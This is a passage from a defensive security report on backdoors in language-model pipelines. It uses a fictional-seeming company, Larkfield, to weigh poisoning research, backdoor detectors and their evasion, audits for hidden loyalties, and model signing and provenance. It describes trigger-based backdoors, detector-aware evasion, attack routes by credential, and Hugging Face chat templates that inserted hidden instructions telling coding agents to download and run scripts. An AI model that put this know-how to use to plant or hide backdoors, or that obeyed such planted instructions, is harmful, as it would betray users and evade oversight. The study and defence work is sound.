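*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. As a kind of memory, the model looks up short sequences of words in a huge table and mixes the stored values into its calculations. The researchers retrained only the 32.8 million parameters that connect the table to the rest of the model, or 0.019% of the total.

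The trigger, a short nonsense code, made the model comply with 47.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 64.0% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%. Fogel and colleagues trained a separate checkpoint for each collection, but the one trained on AdvBench also reached 45.0% on HarmBench.

Larkfield's rule of accepting only safetensors files does not help against any of these backdoors. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that a file scanner cannot tell a backdoor in the weights from any of the model's other abilities.

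### What ordinary tests could have caught

The table compares each poisoned model with a clean one on a test without the trigger. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and AIME contains competition mathematics problems.

| Experiment | Ordinary test | Clean | Poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Average of five benchmarks after pretraining | 58.3% | 58.5% | 92.7%, within 32 attempts |
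| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.3% | 83.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 27 billion | AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 60.4% | 83.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 27 billion | Terminal-Bench, 88 tasks | 46.6% | 42.0% | 83.7% |
| Fogel and colleagues, 176 billion | 100 factual questions | 87% | 84% | 64.0% |

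The attack rates are not comparable with each other, because each team defined success differently.

Some of the ordinary tests are also too small to show that the poisoning did no harm. Fogel and colleagues conclude from their 100 questions that the model largely kept its usefulness. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is:

**√(0.87 × 0.13/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points**

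The 95% range therefore runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 7. Comparing the two models question by question could narrow this range. But even if the poisoned model lost three correct answers and gained none, a true loss of 6 points or more would remain plausible. The test would need about 1,100 questions for a 3-point difference to reach two standard errors.

On Terminal-Bench, the clean model completed 41 of the 88 tasks and the edited one 37, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

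The larger Kerkoporta model is the exception, having lost 7 points on 500 tasks. That is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so the loss is probably real. Most of it came from tasks on which the agent ran out of time. When Syros and colleagues left those out, the scores were 59.2% and 57.9%. Larkfield would probably have rejected a candidate that lost 7 points, but would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which small coding models lost about five points after fine-tuning on clean data.

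A backdoor can also be detected if it activates without its trigger. In one of Wei and colleagues' attacks, text in a biblical style made a model add a link to its answers. The attack worked at least 97.0% of the time, but up to 2.5% of ordinary inputs also activated it. At the highest rate, 25 of Larkfield's 1,000 questions could produce answers with a strange link. The score might not change, since the rest of each answer could be correct, so somebody would have to read the answers or search them for unfamiliar links and commands.

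Most of the other backdoors activated less often without their triggers. Hu and colleagues' models ran the command on at most 0.06% of trigger-free attempts. Zeng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter backdoored model had no such activations in 2,169 ordinary sessions, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.14%.

### Which credential opens which route

Each way of poisoning a model requires control of something different, and Larkfield's permissions decide who has that control.

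| Route | What the attacker must control | Who has that control at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Text that the model learns to imitate | Support staff, and whoever can write to `data/`, which no pipeline role can |
| Changing the training code | The training script or a package it installs | Anyone with `contents: write` or an engineer's account, and the makers of the packages |
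| Fine-tuning the model | A copy of the model, GPUs and a place to put the result | Anyone with the training role, and any code in the training job |
| Editing the weights | The checkpoint before the evaluation job computes its digest | Any code in the training job |
| Poisoning the base model | The published model or Larkfield's copy | Whoever holds the publisher's token, and whoever can write to `base/` |

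Customers can only partly influence the training data, even though they write half of every support conversation. Syros and colleagues explain that fine-tuning normally trains a model to reproduce the assistant's side and uses the rest as context. At Larkfield, staff write the assistant's side. A customer would have to get staff to write the harmful reply many times, whereas someone who had stolen a support agent's password could write it directly. Larkfield should therefore treat the support system's accounts, and the credential that copies conversations into `data/`, as part of the pipeline.

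The training job matters most because code inside it can use three of the five routes. That code can change how the training script behaves, fine-tune the model on extra examples, or edit the weights before the upload. An edit like the one Zeng and colleagues made takes a few hundred small training steps, so it might add little time to a ten-hour job.

The registration and promotion roles allow someone to change which existing file customers receive, but not to poison a model. An attacker who controls the training job needs neither role if the poisoned checkpoint passes the tests and the reviewer approves it. Most of the checkpoints in these experiments would probably have passed the tests.

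Narrow permissions still help because they limit how many people and programs have such control. At Larkfield, the most useful steps are to cut the number of packages in the training job and give nobody routine write access to `data/` or `base/`. The company should record the digest of each base model it downloads, so that a later change at the publisher cannot reach the pipeline unnoticed.

### Whether real attacks would be harder

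These experiments may make the attacker's job look easier than it is. Most use small open models and triggers that the researchers picked, and the models go through less later training than a leading company's would.

Larger models do not seem to be much better protected. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, attack success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues needed no more documents for a 13-billion-parameter model than for a small one, and Fogel and colleagues' result comes from a 176-billion-parameter model. But Zeng and colleagues had less success with a 27-billion-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter one, and Syros and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. None of these experiments used the weights of a leading company's private model.

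The objection that an attacker has to get the trigger in front of the model is weaker, because ordinary text can work better than a nonsense code. Hu and colleagues compared a string of rare characters with file paths that contained a company's name. The rare string triggered the poisoned behaviour in the 4-billion-parameter agent for 10.5% of prompts, against 92.7% for the paths, none of which had appeared in the poisoned documents. Such paths can trigger the behaviour on the target company's own machines without any action by the attacker, and they are unlikely to appear in a public benchmark. Wei and colleagues' triggers could arrive in an ordinary support ticket.

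Later training is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they poisoned the pretraining data and kept every later stage clean. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on people's preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Syros and colleagues' backdoor also survived reinforcement learning, but that training lasted 12 to 22 steps and used at most 200 tasks, which the attacker had chosen. Leading companies train for much longer and on far more varied tasks. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a backdoor survives such training.

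For Larkfield, later training matters only if the backdoor is already in the base model, where it would have to survive fine-tuning on support conversations. There is no later training to remove a backdoor that enters during the training job.

Syros and colleagues also found that a backdoor works less often when the victim runs the model in a way the attacker did not expect. The trigger worked on the 4-billion-parameter model in 97.0% of trials with the agent software used to create its training sessions, but in only 37.3% with a program that issues commands in another format. An outsider who publishes a poisoned model has to guess which software its users will run, but an intruder in Larkfield's pipeline can look it up in the repository.

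## Proofs and trials of backdoor detection

Since a poisoned checkpoint can pass ordinary benchmarks, Larkfield might want its registry to also require a test for backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors, but other researchers report detectors that caught almost every backdoor in their trials.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits.

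The proofs define "undetectable" through a guessing game, which Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, set out step by step. Someone flips a coin and gives the tester either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the tester guesses which it is. The tester's advantage is:

**advantage = |2 × probability of a correct guess − 1|**

A tester who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester has an advantage noticeably above 0. An efficient tester cannot use methods that would take far too long, such as trying every possible key.

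In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a signature and changes its answer if the signature is valid. A tester without the key can't forge a signature, so can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

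In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The signature trick fails here because the part of the model that checks signatures is easy to find in the weights, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore used a different construction, which they proved only for two simple kinds of model.

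One kind, Random Fourier Features, passes each input through a fixed layer of random numbers and trains only a simple classifier on top. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers consider hard because a fast solution would also solve long-studied lattice problems. The other kind is a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The proof for this kind assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern in a few of many dimensions, is hard.

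In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor with ordinary Python tools, so an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones.

### How far the proofs reach

Larkfield has the weights of its own model, so the white-box results matter most to it, but none of them covers an ordinary language model trained in the usual way.

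The proof in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that far from practical. Their own proof covers a class of deep networks and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. However, the network's first layer has to be random and frozen, and the backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

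Choudhary and colleagues extended the sparse PCA construction to pretrained image classifiers. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 against it. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that such copies do not occur naturally. Their own backdoor, for modern image networks, relies on a conjecture instead of a proof, and they assume that the tester has no clean model for comparison.

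*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on attackers who act only through the labels in poisoned training data, meaning the answers that the model learns to give. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule for which inputs are triggers, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule too. However, the defender still has to get those examples, and the proof is about reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

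Kaneko's result does not cover an attacker who writes the weights or controls the randomness of training. At Larkfield, a malicious package in the training job could do both, unlike a support agent who can only slip bad answers into the conversations. So keeping outside code out of that job also denies attackers the kind of access that the undetectability proofs assume.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove an undetectable backdoor without finding it, depending on the task the model performs.

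### Audits for a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find a hidden allegiance in a model without inspecting its weights. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user with extreme views was considering a harmful act that would help the politician, the model was trained to encourage it. The training data also included near misses, such as the same conversation about a different politician, in which the model refused. The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of suitable new conversations and in at most 2.5% of near misses.

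The researchers then tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer. They repeated each one at five levels of knowledge and collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level.

| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
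| The same, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not what activates the loyalty | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model |
| Both | 18% for the right politician and 4–8% for four others, on the 7-billion-parameter model |

These rates are per response, so 17% means that 5 of the 30 answers to direct questions exposed the model. The untrained models gave no such answers, so even this rate would have given an auditor who suspected the right politician good reason to investigate further.

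Petri, an automated auditing agent, did no better without that knowledge. With full knowledge, it drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of its runs on the three main models, but an untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of runs. An audit therefore needs an untrained model as a control.

An attacker might train Larkfield's assistant to steer certain customers towards a rival. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations and still miss any combination Larkfield had not thought of.

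Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 conversations from each dataset for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. Larkfield could screen its support conversations this way before each training run, though it would miss any examples that a malicious package added during the run.

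### Detectors that do well on known attacks

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best detection figures. Its method, UNMASK, is for models that fill in masked words, the type Cao and colleagues backdoored. UNMASK hides each word of a prompt in turn and looks for one that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the words around it. Across 40 settings, covering two attacks and four models, it flagged 99.3% of prompts that contained a trigger and 5% of clean prompts. The best of the existing methods the researchers adapted caught 54.8% of prompts with a trigger at the same false-alarm rate.

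A registry could not use UNMASK to approve a checkpoint, because someone has to supply a prompt that contains the trigger. It belongs in the serving system, where it can check each prompt as it arrives. It also does not work directly on models that generate text from left to right, such as Larkfield's.

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a method that does work on those models. BEAT attaches each prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the refusals largely stop, the prompt probably contains a trigger. On average, BEAT ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a clean one more than 99.6% of the time. However, it is designed to detect only backdoors that switch off refusals, so it would probably miss one that made Larkfield's assistant promise refunds.

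Other methods examine the checkpoint itself. BackFlush (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily. It starts to teach the suspect model and a clean model the same artificial trigger, and flags the suspect if its initial error is much lower. The reported figures of about 1% attack success and 99% accuracy on clean inputs describe models after BackFlush has removed the backdoor, so they do not show how often it misses a poisoned model or flags a clean one.

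Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models in February 2026. The scanner tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples memorised in training, then looks for phrases in them that act like triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, so Larkfield's would fall within the tested range. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

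The scanner mainly finds fixed triggers, and it depends on the model repeating what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter would do this. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text stood out once the researchers compared the model with a second one.

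### Comparing a candidate with a trusted checkpoint

A registry usually has an earlier model that the company trusts, which most of these tests do without. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) shows how useful such a model can be. Bulut fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model many times, sometimes adding a backdoor that made the code it wrote contact a different web address. A script compared each fine-tuned model with the base model and listed the words that the change in weights affected most. A language model then read the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

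This reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. It described the hidden change correctly in all 40 cases. When the description listed the new address as intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47, so it was comparing the change with the stated purpose.

A simpler comparison did at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned one on six example tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. With that list, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47. The difference was larger for adapters, which are small sets of added weights that many teams train instead of changing the whole model. The reviewer caught 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from the outputs and none from the weights. Reading the weights also failed in all 12 cases where the backdoor changed a single character of the address.

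Larkfield could run both comparisons with little effort. It fine-tunes every version from the same base model, so it can use earlier versions to learn what a normal change looks like. These references have to be clean. If version 41 contained the same backdoor as version 42, the comparison would treat the backdoor as normal, and if the base model contained it, there would be no difference to find. Larkfield should keep its reference models where no pipeline role can overwrite them, and start a new set when it changes the base model.

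There is little evidence on backdoor detection in models as large as Larkfield's. Bulut's largest test used only nine backdoored versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites earlier work in which a weight-based test perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the test's score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

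### Why the proofs and the trials disagree

The proofs concern the best possible attacker, who knows every test in advance and designs the backdoor to pass them all. Most trials use known attacks whose designers were not trying to evade the detector.

Khilar tested the same detector against both kinds of attacker. The detector compares a suspect model with a trusted one and picks out the word that the changed weights respond to most unusually. On two small models, it correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then used knowledge of the detector, but no cryptography, to train new backdoors with an added penalty for anything the detector would flag. The detector found none of them, although the backdoors still worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy did not change.

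The proofs mean that passing a backdoor test can never certify a checkpoint in a registry as clean. This limit is strictest for a company that can see only a model's outputs, because the black-box proof covers any classifier. A test is still worth running, because the trials show that it can catch attackers who reuse a published method or do not know which detector they face. The test should supplement the benchmark, which measures something else, and the training job should not be able to read the test's settings. At Larkfield that job can read the whole code repository, so the detector should be kept in a separate repository, although secrecy helps only a little when the detection method is public.

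### What an alarm is worth

Poisoned checkpoints are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false. Let p be the share of checkpoints that are poisoned, d the share of those that the test catches and f the share of clean ones that it flags. Then:

**share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))**

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is poisoned (nobody knows the true share), and a test catches 99.3% of poisoned checkpoints and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Those are UNMASK's rates, although they apply to prompts, not checkpoints. The test would almost certainly catch the poisoned checkpoint, but it would also flag about 50 of the 999 clean ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. With the rates from Bulut's weight comparison, which do apply to checkpoints, there would be about 22 false alarms, and about 4% of alarms would be real.

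For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. To establish that rate, a developer would have to test roughly 3,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm, and Bulut's 320 is already a large number for this field.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, Larkfield's 17 releases a year would produce slightly less than one false alarm a year, few enough for the company to investigate properly. A company that retrains 20 models every night would average one a day.

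A flag should therefore stop the release and start an investigation, without anyone assuming that an attack has taken place. At Larkfield it would go like this:

1. The registry blocks promotion, and customers stay on the current version. The security team copies the flagged checkpoint and the job's logs to its own account. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner cannot repair a model, so the main option is to discard it, but the team will want the evidence first.
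2. If the detector suggested a trigger or a changed behaviour, an engineer tries it on an isolated machine and compares the answers with the previous version's. This can confirm a real backdoor within minutes. A detector that gives only a score offers nothing to try, so Larkfield should prefer one that explains its alarms.
3. The engineer runs a second test that works differently. If two tests with UNMASK's rates made independent errors, about 28% of the checkpoints that both flagged would be poisoned. Real tests tend to share some mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller.
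4. The team checks the training data, the packages and the digest of the base model against the last release.
5. Larkfield retrains the model from the checked inputs on a clean machine and tests the result. If the same warning appears, the cause is probably in the data, the base model or the detector.

The flagged checkpoint stays blocked even if the investigation finds nothing, because neither a failed search for a trigger nor a second test can prove it clean. Larkfield loses little by this because it can train a replacement in ten hours. A company whose training run lasts months would find it much harder to discard a checkpoint over an alarm that is probably false.

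## Tests of model signing and provenance

No test can prove that a checkpoint is clean, so it is especially important that customers receive the exact file Larkfield tested. This currently depends on a digest stored in the registry. A registry administrator could replace both the file and the digest, and the serving system would not detect the change.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those files. A registry administrator without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different file.

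A signature does not show where a model's files came from. Google (2023) argued for adding provenance attestations because signing "cannot answer every question" a user has about a model. For version 42, a signature would establish that Larkfield's workflow approved the files. An attestation would also identify the workflow run and commit that produced them, but neither the signature nor the attestation would be evidence of how the model behaves.

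### Signing and checking a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on 4 April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. In June the group published the signature format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works in three steps:

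1. The signing program lists the digest of every file in a manifest, as Larkfield already does.
2. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.
3. Before loading the model, the recipient's program computes the digests again, compares them with the manifest, and checks both the signature and the identity of the signer.

The signer can use an ordinary private key, but that is another long-lived secret that a thief could copy. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing instead. The workflow presents its identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log that only allows additions, so the attacker who deleted LiteLLM's release runs in October could not have deleted an entry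 there. Anyone can use the log to check the signature after the certificate has expired, and a company can watch it for unexpected signatures.

Larkfield's serving system would run a check like this one:

```shell
model_signing verify ./checkpoint \
  --signature checkpoint.sig \
  --identity "https://github.com/larkfield/model-pipelines/.github/workflows/sign.yml@refs/heads/main" \
  --identity_provider "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
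```

Verification depends mostly on checking the signer's identity, since anybody can sign a poisoned model as themselves. For GitHub Actions, that identity is the address of a workflow file, so all the jobs in one file share it. Larkfield's training job already has `id-token: write` for its cloud role. If the signing job were in the same file, a malicious package in the training job could request a certificate and sign as the signing job. Larkfield therefore keeps the signing job in its own file, in the repository that only the platform team can change.

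The wrong model can also carry a genuine signature from the right identity. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older signed version or another model from the same signer. The serving system has to check the model's name and version too, and Larkfield's also has to keep checking its list of withdrawn models.

### Build levels for provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far a user can trust a provenance attestation. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

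| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing secret away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

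Larkfield's training job would not meet L3 if it signed its own record, because every step in the job can request a signing certificate. A shared cache can also break the isolation between runs, as it did in the TanStack attack of May 2026, whose malicious releases had valid attestations.

Even SLSA L3 does not protect against a malicious package that the training job installs as an ordinary dependency, because the package runs inside the build. A draft extension, *build env track basics*, would let users check the integrity of the build platform, but it would not detect the package either.

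In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs finished model files but does not cover where the training data came from. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records from the data to the model's answers, though each record would be only as reliable as the job that wrote it.

### Files left outside the signature

Many teams sign the weights or the container image but not the small text files around them. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker could do with those files. They left fifteen models untouched and changed only the wrapper (the code that builds the prompt and formats the answer) and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The altered wrapper added a harmless banner to the answer only when a hidden marker in the wrapper matched values in the settings file. Someone who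 inspected either file alone would have had trouble seeing what the two did together.

The banner appeared in 91–100% of answers from the five models in the main test. The altered wrapper changed the score by less than two percentage points on six of seven benchmarks, so ordinary tests would not have raised suspicion.

Arif and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded 75–82% of the time when the defender signed the weights but not the wrapper or the settings file. Signing probably does not explain why the rate was below 100%, because a signature on the weights cannot affect a wrapper it does not cover. The researchers attribute the shortfall to formatting and filtering of the output. They argue that signing the whole bundle would block the attack, since any change to the wrapper would invalidate the signature. They also built a check that compares the wrapper with a trusted digest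 each time the model runs. It blocked the altered wrapper, added less than 0.5% to the response time and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Attackers have used such files against real users. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads, according to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. All five used GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. There may have been fewer victims than the title suggests, since it counts each download as a victim. A scan can also miss malware it was not designed to find.

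Two of the models had a Windows trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that programs loading the model never use. The uploader later rewrote their chat templates, the small programs that turn a conversation into the model's input text. The new templates made the models output a request for users to run a command that started the trojan. In the other three models, a phrase in the user's message caused the template to insert a hidden instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script.

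A signature covering only the weights would have stayed valid throughout, while one covering the complete files would have included the trojan and become invalid when the template later changed. But these were malicious uploads rather than compromised pipelines, so the uploader could have signed each new version. In this situation, signing protects only users who insist on a publisher they already trust.

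Larkfield accepts only safetensors files, which prevents the first trick because the loader rejects any file containing more than the declared weights. This does not prevent the second, since models in that format usually keep the chat template in a separate file. Larkfield's manifest therefore has to include the template, and its wrapper code needs a signature too.

### Signed weights and quantised files

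Publishers often sign the full-precision weights, while users run a quantised copy that somebody else made, which the original signature does not cover. If the person who quantised the model signs the copy, that signature identifies them but does not show that they quantised the original faithfully. An outsider can confirm this only by repeating the quantisation and comparing the results.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained GGUF model weights. For up to 148 of them, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data used in the compression. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the compression without guesswork. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux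 distribution.

The researchers then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. They matched one using only the information on each model's description page. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding, and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight matched exactly on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor. The last file came from an older version of the software, and they never found the right environment for it.

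Quantisation, unlike training, can therefore be repeated exactly if the publisher records a few details. The compiler setting raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only slightly, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference that could be chance. Liu and Tsai could not exactly recreate one input, the calibration data. When they recomputed it from the same text, the values differed slightly, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed model. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself, with its digest.

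Accepting an approximate match instead of an exact one is unsafe, because two untampered compressions of the same model can differ slightly and an attacker could hide changes among those differences. The researchers estimate that random changes to about 0.2% of the weights could be hidden this way, or around 2 million changes in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they tested. Carefully chosen changes were harder to detect. In two of three attempts, small edits to the numbers for a single word changed the model's next word, and none of the statistical checks detected the edits.

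Larkfield compresses its own model, so it can avoid most of the problem by compressing the model before evaluation, then testing and signing the compressed file. It can also repeat the compression on a second, clean machine and compare digests, which would expose a package that altered the weights on the first machine. The digests should cover the complete files, because comparing only the weights, as Liu and Tsai did in their trial, would miss an appended trojan or a changed template.

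This check cannot detect weights that were already poisoned. Earlier research cited by Liu and Tsai produced models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once compressed. Repeating the compression without tampering would reproduce the malicious copy exactly.

### The cost of checking

Checking a signature requires computing a digest of the whole model, which takes up most of the verification time for a large file. In Kliukovkin's tests on Kubernetes, computing the digest during the download added almost no time, partly because the disk was slow. The 140-gigabyte model took 2,220 seconds to arrive, or about 63 megabytes a second, which left the processor ample time to compute the digest as the data came in. With faster storage, this step could add a noticeable delay.

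Kliukovkin did not measure the signature check that follows. The time this check takes should not grow with the size of the model, but keyless signing may require a connection to Sigstore's servers. A company whose servers have no internet access would use its own keys or certificates instead.

Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025) in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) used the GPU to check models as they loaded into its memory, which was up to 269 times faster than the processor-based method they compared it with. Their method also detects files altered on disk after the download, which a check during the download cannot do.

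Larkfield rarely starts new servers and its model is small, so the ordinary method is fast enough. A company that loads hundreds of large models a day would gain more from the GPU version.

### When the signer is compromised

All these tests assume an honest signer, and Gan and Ghodsi state this assumption. It failed in the LiteLLM release of October 2026, when the project's own pipeline signed the malicious version. If an attacker controls the job that signs Larkfield's checkpoints, that job will give a poisoned checkpoint a valid signature.

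The first improvement is to sign in a separate job that installs almost nothing. A malicious package in the training job could then no longer sign a file of its choice. It could still poison the checkpoint before the handover, and the signing job would sign it without detecting the change.

The evaluation job can add a second signature stating that a checkpoint with this digest passed a particular set of questions. The format allows this. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal by ralphbean on Sigstore's issue tracker, describes separate attestations that all refer to one digest of the whole model. The serving system would compute that digest once and check every signature against it. The evaluation job needs its own workflow file, or its signature would have the same identity as the others.

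Both signatures still depend on GitHub, so they do not protect against an attacker who has stolen an owner's account. A third signature, made with a reviewer's hardware key, can protect against this if the serving system requires all three signatures and no GitHub owner can change that system's settings.

The table gives the worst that an attacker could get Larkfield's servers to load if signatures were the only protection:

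| What the attacker controls | Signing job's signature required | Evaluator's signature also required | Reviewer's signature also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint storage, after signing | An older signed model | An older signed model | An older signed model |
| Training job | Any poisoned checkpoint | One that passes the tests | One that passes the tests and the review |
| Signing job | Any file | One that passes the tests | One that passes the tests and the review |
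| A GitHub owner's account | Any file | Any file | One that the reviewer accepts |

The reviewer's signature adds the most protection against a stolen owner's account or a dishonest insider. Gan and Ghodsi mention a real insider, an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. But a hardware key would not have stopped version 42, which its reviewer approved in nine seconds.

Signatures can't stop a backdoor that passes the tests and looks normal to the reviewer, but they narrow the search after an attack. If all three signatures are valid and the digests match, nobody swapped the file after the evaluation, so investigators can start with the training job and its inputs.

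### Adoption

The best-known user is NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but an NVIDIA security white paper describes signing as started and complete coverage as an eventual goal. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, reports that Google is prototyping it for Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets.

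Publishers' signatures help only if users check them, and checking is still largely manual. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software compares checksums automatically, but to check the signature, customers have to find the right version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate command. They are told to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. Someone who took over the catalogue could replace all three files, so a careful customer would save the certificate once and compare later copies with it. Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations check signatures before loading a model.

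### Whether a secure registry makes signing unnecessary

In *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, Kalu and Davis (2025) argue for signing because copies can leave the registry, for example through a mirror site, a company's internal cache or a disk carried into an isolated network. A signature stays with such a copy even though the registry's access rules no longer apply to it. Some engineers doubt that signing is worth the trouble when a registry already controls who can publish and keeps a log. Kalu and Davis partly agree, accepting that signatures can be redundant for someone who downloads directly from a well-protected registry.

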